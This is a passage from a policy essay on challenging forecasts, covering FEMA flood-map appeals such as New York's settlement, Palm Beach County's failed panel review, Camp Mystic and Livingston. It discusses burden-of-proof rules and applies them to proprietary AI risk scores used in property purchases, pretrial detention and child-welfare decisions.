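FEMA had called the 4-foot gap "unremarkable" and within normal uncertainty. That was reasonable for a single storm, since a surge model that tracks dozens of storms will miss a few badly, and one miss doesn't discredit it. But FEMA had used the simulated height as an input to the flood estimate, although people had recorded how high the water really came. In the river example, the wrong answer of 252 is inside the 90 percent interval of 189 to 262, so it is "within normal uncertainty", but it is still wrong by a known amount in a known direction. An uncertainty range is for errors that nobody has found yet. When somebody finds one, the agency should correct it, however wide the range.

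The same goes for the Technical Mapping Advisory Council's idea of treating a challenger's estimate as confirming FEMA's if it falls within one standard deviation of it. That is sensible when two competent teams get different answers and neither can point to a mistake in the other's work. It is a bad rule once a challenger has identified a mistake, since several mistakes could each change the estimate by less than that margin and together move the line a long way.

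The city also attacked the way FEMA had checked its model. FEMA had validated it on 3 of the 30 storms, while the city used all 30. If the model gets one of the 30 storms badly wrong, a random sample of three will include that storm only 10 percent of the time. The other weakness was FEMA's small sample of tides. The same storm floods far more of the city at high tide than at low tide, and FEMA had used 60 storm-tide combinations, or two for each storm. If two tides are drawn at random, there is a one-in-four chance that both fall in the higher half, which makes the storm look worse than it usually would be, and an equal chance that both fall in the lower half, which makes it look milder. The city used 114,480 combinations, an average of 3,816 per storm, which nearly eliminates this source of error.

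By the city's figures, 230,000 residents lived in the high-risk zone instead of 400,000. Daniel Zarrilli, who ran the city's resiliency office, said in E&E News' *New York City, a climate change leader, challenges enlarged flood maps* that the floodplain had clearly grown since the 1983 maps, though by less than FEMA's draft showed.

An outside check on a city's estimate matters because its residents pay the premiums, which gives the city a motive to find a low number. Hurricane Sandy reached 11.3 feet at the Battery in 2012, measured from a slightly different zero than FEMA's figures. FEMA put the 1-percent flood at 11.6 feet, which made Sandy roughly a 1-percent flood. In January 2016, researchers led from the Stevens Institute of Technology used storms going back to the 1700s to estimate that Sandy was a 260-year event, according to the Fund for a Better Waterfront, a local campaign group.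 If so, the 1-percent flood must be lower than Sandy, which supports the city's case for lowering FEMA's figure but not the exact size of the reduction.

In October 2016, FEMA agreed to revise the maps with the city's data and to pay for the work, which has since taken years. Because this was a settlement, no panel or court ruled on whether a 4-foot error in one storm made the map "incorrect". The city didn't need a ruling because it had found a mistake it could check against a measurement, calculated how it affected the estimate of the 1-percent flood, and produced a full replacement.

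### What Palm Beach County could not show

Palm Beach County had several plausible complaints but could not take any of those about modelling that far. In July 2021 it argued that all 52 sheets of FEMA's draft maps for the study area were wrong. FEMA rejected most of the appeal in January 2023, and the county then asked for a Scientific Resolution Panel, an independent group of experts who review technical disputes between FEMA and a community.

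The county's main complaint was about wind. A model calculates how much water a hurricane pushes ashore from the wind and air pressure at a grid of points across the sea. In the southernmost 12 miles of the county those points were 3 nautical miles apart, but in the northern 32 miles they were 15 apart, wide enough to blur the strongest winds near a storm's centre. No fine grid existed for the whole study area, so the county instead removed the fine grid from the south, reran three simulated storms on the coarse grid alone, and found that peak water levels changed by up to 8 feet.

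In the county's model runs, changing the wind resolution shifted water levels by 8 feet. If that were right, the northern maps would have been useless. FEMA ran the same comparison and got changes between −0.5 and +0.3 feet. The National Institute of Building Sciences panel believed FEMA, with good reason. The county could not reproduce FEMA's original results even with the same software version and input files, and its water levels differed from FEMA's by as much as 9 feet in places. In one storm, the biggest changes appeared in the north, where the county had not altered the wind grid at all. Something was wrong with the county's set-up, and the panel decided it could not rely on any of the county's runs.

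Several other complaints did not depend on those runs. FEMA's contractors had used 24 sets of mesh and settings files for different storms, filled in some canals less than 120 feet wide to keep the simulation stable, and calculated one error figure for all of South Florida, although the model seemed to fit better around Palm Beach. The county also asked why FEMA had not tested the model on Hurricanes Frances and Jeanne, which came ashore just to the north in 2004. The panel agreed that adding them could make the model more accurate in the northern part of the study area. One boundary that should have followed a sand dune ran across a swimming pool, which the panel conceded was "not optimal", though FEMA's guidance did not forbid it.

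The panel answered nearly all of this by saying that the county had not submitted new flood heights or maps, so nobody could tell whether any of these flaws changed the result. The panel settled one question itself. The county doubted that three months of tides were representative, so the panel looked at several years of predicted tides and found that they differed by less than 0.1 foot. It did not try to check the questions that were more expensive to answer.

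The county won only on ground heights. It had supplied newer lidar data for several map sheets, and FEMA accepted the data and redrew those sheets before the panel met. (The panel's report lists 21 redrawn sheets in one place and 9 in another.) FEMA moved the edges of the zone to fit the new terrain but did not rerun its model of waves crossing the land. The county would have preferred a rerun but agreed the difference was probably small.

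The county argued that it did not have to send maps because Congress had not required them. The statute requires information indicating that the map is incorrect, and the county said it could provide this without redoing the whole study, which was impossible in 90 days. The panel agreed that redoing the study in 90 days was "not practical" but still held that the regulation required new flood heights. FEMA argued that the words "more correct" make appeals easier, because a town with a better analysis can win even if FEMA has made no outright mistake. That is true for a town in New York's position. But the same words rule out an appeal by a town that has found a flaw and lacks the money or time to redo the study.

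Four engineers and a meteorologist thus decided whether FEMA may demand more proof than Congress did, which is a legal question. A statute overrides a regulation that conflicts with it, but FEMA can reply that its regulation doesn't conflict because it only sets out how to prove that a map is incorrect. A court could reasonably rule either way.

The 90-day limit hurt this county less than it would hurt most counties, because the appeal period opened about 16 months after FEMA issued the draft maps and the county's consultants had already written reviews of the study in October 2020. The county's biggest handicap was the failure to reproduce FEMA's results. A few days with FEMA's modellers might have fixed that, though more time alone might not have. The regulation does not oblige FEMA to help an appellant get the model running, even though the rest of the appeal depends on it.

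### Error, effect or replacement

An appeals process can require a challenger to show that the forecast contains an error, to show that the error affects the result, or to supply a better forecast.

Requiring an appellant to show only that a model contains an error is too lenient, because every large model contains simplifications that a hostile expert can describe as mistakes. A flood model that didn't fill in any canals, for example, might crash or take months to run. A developer with land at the water's edge could use a list of errors like Palm Beach County's to delay a map for years, while people went on building too low.

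Requiring challengers to offer a better forecast makes some sense for flood maps, because there has to be a map. If an appeal removes FEMA's new estimate without replacing it, the old map stays in force, and in New York that map dated from 1983. Even a flawed new estimate may well be closer to the truth than a thirty-year-old one, so it is reasonable to ask challengers what number they would use instead.

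This reasoning does not apply to decisions that an agency can decline to make, such as demolishing a particular house or detaining a particular defendant. If the county needs a 75 percent chance of flooding to take a home, and the owner shows that its 82 percent estimate is unreliable, the county has not shown that the home meets the threshold, even if nobody has produced a better estimate. Sometimes no better estimate exists. A defendant whose "high risk" flag is right 11 percent of the time has a strong objection to being detained because of it, but cannot offer the court a more accurate prediction of their own behaviour. If challengers had to provide a better estimate, an agency could win by relying on forecasts of things that nobody can forecast accurately.

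The remaining issue is the effect of the error. A flaw matters only if it changes the result for people, but calculating its effect usually means rerunning the model, which the agency can do far more easily than anyone else. FEMA, for example, repeated the county's wind test, which the county itself could not get to work.

### Making the agency answer

One solution is for the challenger to show a flaw that could plausibly change the result, and for the agency then to either show that the flaw doesn't change it or correct the flaw. FEMA's rules already do this for arithmetic errors. An appellant who identifies one doesn't have to redo the map, because FEMA performs the calculations and makes the changes. The same approach could apply to other kinds of error.

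American courts use several versions of this split. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, workers who show that a hiring test screens out far more people of one race win unless the employer shows that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the workers can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The employer must defend the test even if the workers have no alternative to offer. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Supreme Court held that when a trial has violated a defendant's constitutional rights, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), by contrast, the Court required veterans who had received defective notices about their benefit claims to show that the defect had harmed them.

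The stakes partly explain why the two rulings differ, and an agency can use them to choose its own rule. If the forecast decides only who must buy insurance, making the owner show that an error was harmful, as in *Sanders*, is tolerable as long as the owner can get the model files and help running them. If the forecast can take a home or send someone to jail, the *Chapman* approach fits better, and the agency should have to rule out any effect of the error on the outcome before it relies on the forecast.

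The rule needs a test for when the burden shifts, or in practice it becomes the error-only rule. Two requirements would keep out most trivial complaints. The challenger should provide evidence from outside the model, such as a measured water level, a survey or a count of correct and incorrect flags, and a rough calculation showing that the flaw could move someone across the trigger.

Under that test, New York's evidence on the 1950 storm would have shifted the burden even without the 114,480 combinations or the new count of residents. Palm Beach County would have lost most of its points again. It offered no outside evidence that the filled canals or the many mesh files distorted the water levels, and FEMA had already answered the complaint about the wind grid with a rerun. The county would have had a better chance with its question about Frances and Jeanne. FEMA had used both storms to test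 its neighbouring model for central Florida, so it could have run them through the southern model and compared the results with water marks inside Palm Beach County. The model might have passed, but the county would have had an answer. Instead, it was told that its question was valid and advised to apply for a map revision later.

Agencies will object that this rule will cause delays, since anyone can commission a rough calculation and each rerun of a coastal model takes time and money. An agency can limit the cost by collecting all complaints until the appeal period closes and answering them with one set of reruns. It can also run its model on every well-recorded past storm before it publishes the map, to find the 4-foot errors before appellants do.

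### When only the company can run the model

Splitting the work matters most when outsiders cannot run the model, as is common with commercial AI. Suppose a county buys forecasts from a company whose neural network estimates each house's chance of flooding over the next 30 years. The company runs the network on its own computers and gives nobody else access. County law allows compulsory purchase of houses with a chance above 75 percent. The forecasts put 200 houses above that threshold, including the Medina family's at 82 percent.

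The company has also published the model's reconstruction of a 2016 flood in the town, which shows water in 90 houses. Insurance claims, photographs and mud lines show that the water reached 60 of those houses and no others, so a third of the houses the model showed as flooded stayed dry.

The residents can't rerun the model, but they can do some arithmetic. A chance of 82 percent over 30 years corresponds to about 5.6 percent a year. If the model overstates the yearly chance of flooding by as much as it overstated the 2016 flood, the true figure is two-thirds of that, or 3.7 percent, and over 30 years

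1 − 0.963³⁰ ≈ 0.68

which is below the 75 percent trigger. The same correction brings any house that scores below about 88 percent under the trigger. Suppose that 70 of the 200 houses are in that range. A house that scores 98 percent still comes out at 92.

This calculation from a single flood is too crude to use as a forecast, but it shows that the flaw could matter, and for whom. The model's mistakes probably cluster at the edge of the flooded area, so the correction is too large for the lowest houses and too small for some of the higher ones.

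| What the residents must do | The 70 houses scoring 75 to 88 percent | The other 130 houses |
|---|---|---|
| Show an error | The county cannot use the forecast | The county cannot use the forecast, although many of them will very probably flood |
| Show the exact effect of the error | The residents lose, because only the company can calculate it | The purchases go ahead |
| Supply a better forecast | The residents lose unless they pay for a full flood study and the county accepts it as better | The purchases go ahead |
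| Show a flaw that could matter, which the county must then answer | The county must rerun the model or drop the forecast | The purchases go ahead, unless the owners find another flaw |

The residents could not meet FEMA's rule for misapplied methods, because it requires the appellant to apply "the same basic methods" with the changes itemised, and the company's model is closed. They could instead argue that the whole method is wrong and hire an engineer to build an ordinary river model. Suppose that model put the Medinas' chance at 58 percent, against the company's 82. The two models could be tested on the same past floods to find out which is more accurate, but only if the company agreed. By refusing, it could prevent anyone from proving a rival forecast more accurate.

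When the county bears the burden of proof, the company's secrecy becomes the county's problem, as SAS's secrecy became the Houston school district's. The county first has to reproduce the original score of 82. The company would run the stored inputs through the stored version of the model while an independent expert watches. If the company has retrained the network and deleted the old version, or if the same inputs give 82 on Monday and 74 on Tuesday, nobody can reproduce the score, and the county should lose for the same reason Palm Beach County did.

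The company would next correct the flaw, list every change and rerun the model on the 2016 flood and any others with good records. If the corrected model matches those floods and scores the Medinas' house at 71 percent, the purchase is canceled. If the score is 79 percent, the county has answered the objection, and the family needs a different one, perhaps based on a survey of their ground height.

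The company should not be allowed to change anything else in the same rerun. Singh and Castillo's 78 equally accurate models of reoffending disagreed about hundreds of people, and a company with that many versions to choose from could probably find a defensible one that keeps the Medinas' score above 75. If there are several equally good ways to correct the flaw, the county should use the one that gives the lowest score, for the reasons that favour Catalonia's version of that rule.

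A correction may also raise a neighbour's score. If a neighbouring family's score goes from 74 to 77, they have had no notice of the change and no chance to object, so the county must give them a new appeal period. FEMA follows a similar practice when one community's appeal changes flood hazards in another community that has not yet had an appeal period.

None of this works unless the purchase contract requires the company to provide scores that an outside expert can reproduce, keep every version of the model for as long as anyone can appeal, and rerun the model at a price fixed in advance. A company that refuses those terms can still sell the county forecasts that are used only for warning letters.

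Similar arithmetic can help a defendant. The flag is right 11 percent of the time where police arrest 3 percent of released defendants for violence. In a court where they arrest 0.3 percent, the same flag is right only 1.2 percent of the time. A public defender can work that out from the local arrest rate without seeing the software, and it should be enough to make the prosecution show what a flag means in that court.

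A defendant with two days to prepare will seldom get that far, so a flaw that one defendant proves should count as proven in every later case that uses the tool. Flood appeals already work this way, since a corrected map changes the line for every house along the river, including those whose owners never objected. The court should also stop relying on the flag until the county has answered.

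## Correcting single cases

Most owners in the flood zone think the map is wrong about their own house but don't dispute FEMA's river model. FEMA lets them apply for a correction at any time, even after the 90-day appeal period has closed, without redoing a flood study.

### From the survey to the bank

The map gives the house on the bend a ground height of 101 feet and a flood height of 102. The owner hires a surveyor to measure the lowest ground touching the building, hoping to get the house out of the zone. Suppose the surveyor measures 103 feet and records it on an elevation certificate. The owner sends FEMA the certificate and papers that identify the property. FEMA charges no fee and normally decides within 60 days of receiving everything it needs.

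FEMA's reviewer compares the lowest ground with the base flood elevation. If the base flood elevation is 102 feet, FEMA issues a map amendment when the lowest ground is at 102 feet or higher and refuses one when it is at 101.9 feet. The reviewer does not reconsider the 102-foot figure. An owner who disputes it needs a new river study and usually a town willing to appeal.

FEMA's letter ends the federal insurance requirement, but the lender decides whether to keep its own, according to *NFIP FAQ For Property Owners*, a guide from Montana's natural resources department (DNRC). The survey does not change the house's chance of flooding, which was already about 10 percent over 30 years. The letter lapses when FEMA next redraws the map, unless the agency renews it.

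### High ground and raised ground

A builder owns the empty lot next door, where the ground really is at 101 feet. The builder raises the site to 102 feet with earth and asks FEMA for its other kind of letter, the one for land raised with fill. FEMA makes the same comparison, but it charges a fee and requires the town to certify that the site is reasonably safe from flooding. Both sites end up outside the zone, though the homeowner only corrected a mistake about the land while the builder changed it.

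FEMA approves most requests to take properties out of a flood zone. Between October 2024 and late August 2025, it approved more than 6,700 ordinary requests, or 86 percent, and nearly 2,900 requests based on fill, or 93 percent, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Cities Fight to Get Off FEMA's Flood Maps* (2025). By those percentages, about 1,100 ordinary requests and 220 fill requests failed.

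These rates are weak evidence that FEMA is lenient. An owner whose surveyor finds the ground below the flood height has no reason to apply. A builder can keep adding earth until the ground is high enough, which may be why fill requests are approved even more often. To check whether its letters are sound, FEMA would have to track how many of the buildings later flood. If 6,700 buildings each have less than a 1 percent chance of flooding in a year, fewer than 67 should flood in an average year. If 150 flood year after year, FEMA's flood heights are too low.

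### Camp Mystic

Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas, is the best-known case of buildings being removed from FEMA's 100-year flood zone. FEMA put the camp in the zone in 2011, then removed 15 buildings at the original riverside site in 2013 and 15 more at a newer site, Cypress Lake, in 2019 and 2020 (Foley, Keller and Mustian 2025, *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*, Associated Press). By the camp's calculations, some of the exempted properties were within 2 feet of the flood level. Before dawn on July 4, 2025, a flood at the original site killed 25 campers, two counselors and the camp's co-executive director.

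The flood was far larger than the one on the map. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the river carried between 255,000 and 265,000 cubic feet of water per second just below the camp. *Guadalupe River Hydrologic Assessment for the July 4, 2025 Flood Event* (Pantell, 2025), a report for the county three weeks after the flood, put the 1,000-year flow on that branch at about 100,000. The 1-percent flood, which decides where the line on the map goes, is smaller still. Pantell's hurried model put the 2025 peak at only about 104,000, but it also put the water near the camp almost 2 feet too low. An engineer who heads the Texas floodplain managers' association told the Associated Press that buildings 2 or 3 feet higher might still have been lost.

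The map may have been wrong, and the flood less rare than estimated. The same branch carried 84,000 cubic feet per second in 1932, according to Bose and colleagues. A river that reaches 84,000 and then 260,000 within a century probably does not have a 1,000-year flow of 100,000. If the estimates for rare floods were too low, the mapped flood height may have been too low, and FEMA was comparing the camp's elevation with a doubtful water level. First Street, a company that models climate risk, also thinks the map understates the danger because it leaves out heavy rain on small streams.

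There is no good evidence that the letters caused the deaths. Most of the victims were sleeping in two cabins that stand in the floodway, the most dangerous part of the zone, according to the Texas Tribune's *Along Guadalupe River, more than a dozen summer camps have structures* (2025). Foley and colleagues do not list the 15 buildings at that site that FEMA removed from the zone, and the map cannot show whether the two cabins were among them, because an amendment does not change the map.

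The camp's emergency planning was much more clearly connected to the deaths. Texas required every youth camp to have a written evacuation plan for each building, whether or not it was in a flood zone. According to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), the camp's plan told girls to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions. Keeping the buildings in the zone would not have given the camp an evacuation plan. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., and the evacuation began shortly after 3:00. The water on the road by the cabins was then about an inch deep, and the committees concluded that every camper could still have walked to higher ground.

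The letters loosened the rules on insurance and construction, but they addressed a narrower question than parents would have asked. An adult can reasonably choose not to insure a house 1 foot above the 1-percent flood level, but a margin of less than 2 feet is thin for a cabin full of sleeping eight-year-olds beside a river that rose more than 20 feet in just over two hours.

Texas has since separated the two questions. A law signed in September 2025 bars the state from licensing a camp with a cabin in a floodplain, with narrow exceptions, and a FEMA map amendment does not exempt a cabin. That fits the threshold rule, under which a very bad outcome justifies acting on a small probability. But a camp whose cabins stand on high ground inside a badly drawn line can't correct the mistake with a survey. Texas could accept surveys but compare the ground with the level of a much rarer flood, such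 as the 0.2-percent-annual-chance flood plus a few feet.

### Livingston

Livingston, Montana, a town of about 8,000 on the Yellowstone River, got its whole flood map replaced. In the early 2000s FEMA presented a study by the US Army Corps of Engineers that put hundreds of homes at high risk. The mapmakers had ignored a 1930s levee because the Corps had not certified it. According to Montana DNRC's *Floodplain Mapping Information for Landowners*, FEMA's rules still allow a levee to reduce the mapped risk only if a professional engineer certifies that it meets the agency's standards. The city hired its own contractor, spent about $270,000 and got a flood zone 95 percent smaller, according to High Country News, a magazine about the American West. FEMA adopted the new map in 2011.

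The change opened farmland east of town to development, and the county's new hospital went up there on a site raised with fill. In June 2022 the river near Livingston reached 55,200 cubic feet per second, breaking the previous record of 40,600, according to USGS's *June 2022 Floods in the Upper Yellowstone River Basin* (2024). Water covered some of the eastern land that the appeal had removed from the floodway. The hospital stayed dry, but the flood cut off its entrance road, and officials evacuated the patients.

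Critics of the appeal can't use the flood as proof that the smaller map was wrong. USGS rates the flood as rarer than a 0.2-percent flood, even with the 2022 peak included in the record, so it would be expected to pass even an accurate 1-percent line. The eleven years before the flood don't show that the city was right either, since a town has about a 90 percent chance of going that long without a 1-percent flood.

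A better test would use the high-water marks that USGS staff surveyed along the Yellowstone, from above Livingston to well below it. An engineer could run the Corps's model and the contractor's model at 55,200 cubic feet per second and see which comes closer to the marks. The result would show which model better represents the valley and the levee, but not how often such a flow occurs.

### Appeals that fix one kind of mistake

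Livingston and Camp Mystic both asked FEMA to shrink the flood zone. Sarah Pralle, a political scientist at Syracuse University, told High Country News that nearly all challenges do. An owner whose home is wrongly outside the zone saves money by not contesting the mistake. Glenn Heistand, the engineer who leads FEMA's map updates in Illinois, told The Assembly, a news site, that the usual reaction is "I don't want you to put a flood plain on me."

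Suppose a new flood map wrongly puts 500 homes inside the flood zone and wrongly leaves out another 500. Appeals remove 300 of the wrongly included homes from the zone, but they also remove 90 homes that the map had correctly included.

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Homes wrongly inside the zone | 500 | 200 |
| At-risk homes wrongly outside | 500 | 590 |
| All mistakes | 1,000 | 790 |
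| Weighted total, if missing a home is 9 times as bad as a needless inclusion | 5,000 | 5,510 |
| Weighted total, if a needless inclusion is 3 times as bad as missing a home | 2,000 | 1,190 |

After the appeals, the map has 21 percent fewer mistakes, but 90 more families at risk believe they are safe. Whether the map is better overall depends on the decision it is used for. The two weighted rows use the illustrative cost ratios given earlier for required insurance and compulsory purchase. Under those ratios, the appeals make the map worse for deciding who should carry insurance and much better for deciding whose home the county may take. The gains and losses are equal when missing a home is 300/90, or about 3.3, times as bad as including one needlessly.

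The 90 mistakes can happen without fraud or careless surveying. On the river with 50 years of records, the mapped flood height is 102 feet, but the true 1-percent flood could be higher. An owner whose ground is at 102.5 feet gets a letter. If the estimated flow has the standard error of 22 worked out earlier, there is about a 24 percent chance that the true flood height is above that ground. In the example, 90 of the 390 successful requests, or 23 percent, are mistaken. Appeals therefore bring the agency only cases in which its forecast was too high or its uncertainty happened to favor the owner.

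FEMA could look for the other 500 homes itself. It already has newer lidar for much of the country and could compare the ground height beside each house just outside the line with the base flood elevation. Under the insurance ratio, finding 57 of the 500 would be enough to offset the harm done by the mistaken letters. Those 57 families would need notice and a chance to object, because correcting the map without them would also be unfair. When a single survey shows that the terrain data are 2 feet off, the agency should also check the neighbors in both directions.

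Appeals that correct only the scores that were too high are easier to defend for detention than for flood maps, because a wrongly detained person loses much more than someone who buys insurance they don't need. But if an agency retrains its model on the corrected cases, the new model will have the same bias, and its scores will be too low for people who resemble those who appealed.

### Three objections to a score

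A person who says an AI forecast about them is wrong may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence. The child-welfare examples in the table are invented.

| Objection | Flood zone | Child-welfare score | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The ground is at 103 feet, not 101 | An earlier report in the file concerns another family | Correct the entry and rerun the model |
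| The model omits a relevant fact | The house stands on posts, with its floor at 106 feet | The adult named in earlier reports has moved away | An official weighs the fact and records the reasons |
| The model is wrong for everyone like me | The map ignores the levee, so it includes every house behind it | The score runs high for all families who use public clinics | Compare scores with outcomes for the whole group |

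Of these, FEMA's procedure for single houses handles only a wrong input. It works well because the agency has published the rule, an outsider can measure the input, and the reviewer has almost no discretion. An agency that uses a score should do the same. Once the parent shows that the report belongs to another family, the county should delete it, rerun the model and act on the new result, without asking whether the parent's family seems deserving. It should also look for the cause, since a clerk or program that merged two families' files has probably merged others.

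A model can't take account of a fact it has no input for. FEMA's rule uses the lowest ground touching the building and ignores the posts, so the house stays in the zone although a 102-foot flood would pass beneath the floor. For a defendant, the rule for updating odds gives a rough idea of how much an omitted fact should change the forecast. A "high risk" flag that is right 11 percent of the time corresponds to odds of 12 to 97. If the defendant has kept the same job for ten years, and this is half as common among people later arrested for violence as among others, the odds fall to 6 to 97, or about 6 percent.

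A judge who gives full weight to a person's ten years in a job overstates the effect if the score already reflects some of it. People with ten years in a job tend to be older and to have shorter records, and the tool already uses age and record, so part of the job's effect is counted twice. The judge therefore has to know which inputs the score uses. Often nobody has measured how common such a fact is in each group, so the adjustment remains a judgment.

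One person's case can hardly ever prove that a model is wrong for everyone like them. Even when the tool performs exactly as advertised, 89 of every 100 people it flags are flagged wrongly, so flagging a defendant who would never hurt anybody doesn't show that the tool is inaccurate. Evidence of that has to come from a group of similar people. If police arrested only 3 of 100 earlier defendants who had the same flag and had completed a particular treatment program, against the 11 expected, luck alone would produce so low a number about once in 300 tries. The evidence would be much weaker if a lawyer had searched through 50 such groups to find that one, because at least one of the 50 would look that good by chance about 16 percent of the time.

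Agencies can fail people by answering the wrong objection. A county that tells a clinic patient "we checked, and your data are correct" has checked the inputs but not answered the complaint. Correcting cases one at a time can also hide a general fault, as it did in Australia's robo-debt scheme. A log of successful objections would help reveal such faults. If families who use public clinics make up a tenth of all cases but 40 of the last 100 corrections, the county should test the model instead of treating each correction as a single case.

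### When changing the facts lowers the risk

The builder who raised the lot used algorithmic recourse by changing the land to get a different decision. In this case, the change also lowers the real risk, because water reaches higher ground less often whatever the map shows. Raising the site from 101 to 102 feet cuts its chance of flooding over 30 years from 55 percent to 26 percent.

A second foot of earth, raising the ground to 103, would cut it to about 10 percent, but the builder gets the letter at 102 and may stop there. With a cut-off, people have a reason to do just enough to clear it, and the forecast is least reliable for cases close to the cut-off.

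The added earth also takes up space that floodwater would otherwise occupy. Federal rules generally let communities fill the outer part of the flood zone as long as the combined effect raises the 1-percent flood by no more than a foot. If builders on the bend together used the full allowance, that flood would reach 103 feet, and the neighbor whose natural ground is at that height would have a 26 percent chance of flooding over 30 years, up from 10 percent. Scores with a quota can shift a burden in a similar way. If a police force visits the 100 people with the highest scores, the person ranked 101st takes the place of anyone who gets off the list.

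Livingston's hospital shows that recourse can remove one danger and leave another. The fill kept water out of the building but did not protect the road, and a hospital that ambulances can't reach has to move its patients anyway.

With scores about people, an input may be a sign of the danger rather than a cause. Suppose a county's child-welfare score rises with every recorded visit to a public clinic. A parent who learns this can lower the score by staying away, but the child is then less likely to see a doctor, so the real risk rises. A parent who completes treatment for addiction may lower both the score and the risk. Before an agency advises people on how to improve a score, it should have evidence that those who made the change had better outcomes, not just lower scores, than similar people who didn't.

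Recourse is also a poor substitute for a correction. If FEMA has the ground height wrong, the owner should need only a survey, without having to raise the land. If a parent's file contains another family's report, the county should delete the report rather than send the parent on a course to lower the score. It should also delete any investigation that began because of the report, since that investigation may otherwise raise the parent's score the next time somebody calls.

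## Choosing who decides and what applies during an appeal

Letting FEMA itself decide requests based on surveyed ground heights does little harm, because anyone who compares the ground height with the flood height will get the same answer. Disputes over a river model are harder to settle, because competent engineers can disagree and FEMA has already taken a position. Anyone designing an appeals process has to choose who decides such disputes and which forecast applies in the meantime.

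| Decider | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency that made the forecast | Low | High, and it can rerun the model | Months; 18 for most of Palm Beach County's appeal | Complete, until someone goes further |
| A panel of outside experts | High, if the challenger helps choose it | High on technical questions, none on law | 90 days once it exists | Strong, with exceptions for the agency |
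| A court | Highest | Low on modeling | Years | Can cancel a forecast, but seldom replaces it |
| A person reviewing a machine's score | Usually low, as an employee of the agency | Varies from person to person | Minutes to days | One case at a time |

### The agency first

FEMA makes the first decision on every flood map appeal. According to FEMA's guidance, its staff or its mapping contractor check whether the appellant's data are more correct than FEMA's, and the contractor recommends an answer. The community then has 30 days to comment on the decision.

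One large advantage of this arrangement is that the people deciding can rerun the model. They can also change their minds quickly. Scituate and Marshfield, two towns on the Massachusetts coast, filed two appeals, each prepared by a different engineering firm, against FEMA's 2013 draft maps. Outside experts rejected the first. About two weeks after the towns learned of the rejection, FEMA accepted the second, which used another method, and agreed to redraw the maps without being forced to, according to the Town of Scituate.

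Many other appeals took a long time to resolve. FEMA's regulations had long let it send a dispute to an independent scientific body, but it had nearly always preferred to negotiate with the community. In 2010 it set up a standing system of expert panels. According to the guidance attached to *Procedure Memorandum No. 58* (Bellomo, 2010), this was partly to show that FEMA was not "both judge and jury" for its own maps. Congress wrote the system into law two years later.

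### The Scientific Resolution Panel

Only a community, meaning a town, county, tribe or other body that can make floodplain rules, can ask for a Scientific Resolution Panel. It must have submitted conflicting data during the 90-day appeal period and then spent at least 60 days in consultation with FEMA. Under the U.S. Code, it must ask within 120 days after the appeal period ends, unless FEMA allows longer. Under FEMA's 2023 fact sheet, *Scientific Resolution Panels*, the 120 days instead run from the start of consultation, and a community that has not yet used a panel can also request one within 30 days of FEMA's letter deciding the appeal.

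An owner can't request a panel. But if the community takes its dispute to one, it can ask the panel to decide owners' appeals too, and the panel may side with an owner against both FEMA and the town. If the town accepts the map, an owner can't get a panel, however strong the evidence, and must go to court.

The National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit under contract to FEMA, keeps a pool of experts and draws up a shortlist for each dispute. The shortlist excludes FEMA employees, residents of the state concerned and anyone with an interest in the result. The community picks at least three of the five panel members and FEMA picks the rest. Agencies rarely let a challenger choose the majority. But the experts come from the same profession as FEMA's engineers, so they are probably better at spotting a bad calculation than at questioning a standard method.

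Panelists need ten years' experience and spend the equivalent of two to five days on a case, working remotely over three months, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Scientific and Technical Experts Wanted*. For a panel of five, that is 10 to 25 working days. That is enough time to check whether an argument is coherent, but not to build a coastal model. So when a community has found a flaw but has not calculated its effect, as in Palm Beach County, the panel can't do the calculation for it.

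By law, the panel may also use only data that the two sides have already given FEMA, and on each point it must choose one side's answer rather than propose its own. Suppose FEMA puts the flood height at the river bend at 102 feet, the town's engineer says 100.5, and the panel thinks the best estimate is 101.2. The town's figure is 0.7 feet off and FEMA's is 0.8, so the town wins. The house with its ground at 101 feet then leaves the flood zone, even though all five experts may believe that the 1-percent flood would reach it.

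The restriction gives each side a reason to submit a figure it can defend, since a town that had claimed 99 feet would have lost. Labor negotiators use the same method when an arbitrator must accept one side's final offer. The restriction works tolerably well for an insurance requirement, but a panel deciding whether a county could demolish homes should be free to say "we don't know", in which case the county would not be allowed to act.

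FEMA may reject the panel's finding only if following it would leave a substantial flood danger off the map or break the law. It then has 60 days to publish its reasons, and the community can sue. If FEMA accepts the finding, it binds everyone who appealed, and none of them can sue. A community that asks for a panel therefore risks losing its right to go to court, even though FEMA can still reject some findings.

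The exception for danger is reasonable for maps, where the worst result of overriding the panel is usually that some people buy insurance. It should not be copied into a system for detaining defendants. Prosecutors can describe almost any release as a significant threat, so the exception would cover nearly every case the panel decided in a defendant's favor.

Outcomes vary. Douglas County, Nevada, spent four years contesting FEMA's maps of the Carson Valley and sued in 2009. In July 2012 a panel found that FEMA's data did not meet the agency's own mapping standards and would have to be revisited, according to South Tahoe Now. Scituate and Marshfield lost before their panel, and Palm Beach County lost on nearly everything. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and panels hear only the disputes that negotiation failed to settle. FEMA publishes each panel's report, so a county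 considering a panel can read how earlier ones treated similar complaints.

A panel of this kind could judge an AI risk tool. A public defender's office could bring the request on behalf of everyone the tool scores, choose three of the panel's five statisticians, and ask how often the "high risk" flag is right in that county. The statisticians could not decide how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented assault, which is a question for a legislature. Ninety days is also far too long to wait in a cell for a ruling, so the panel could rule only on the tool, and someone else would have to decide each detained person's case sooner.

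### What a court looks at

An appellant who is not bound by a panel can take FEMA's final decision to a federal district court, but must usually have appealed to FEMA first. In a case Rusch describes, opponents of a decision to remove land from the Mississippi floodplain wrote to the city of St. Peters, Missouri, then sued without appealing to FEMA. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them.

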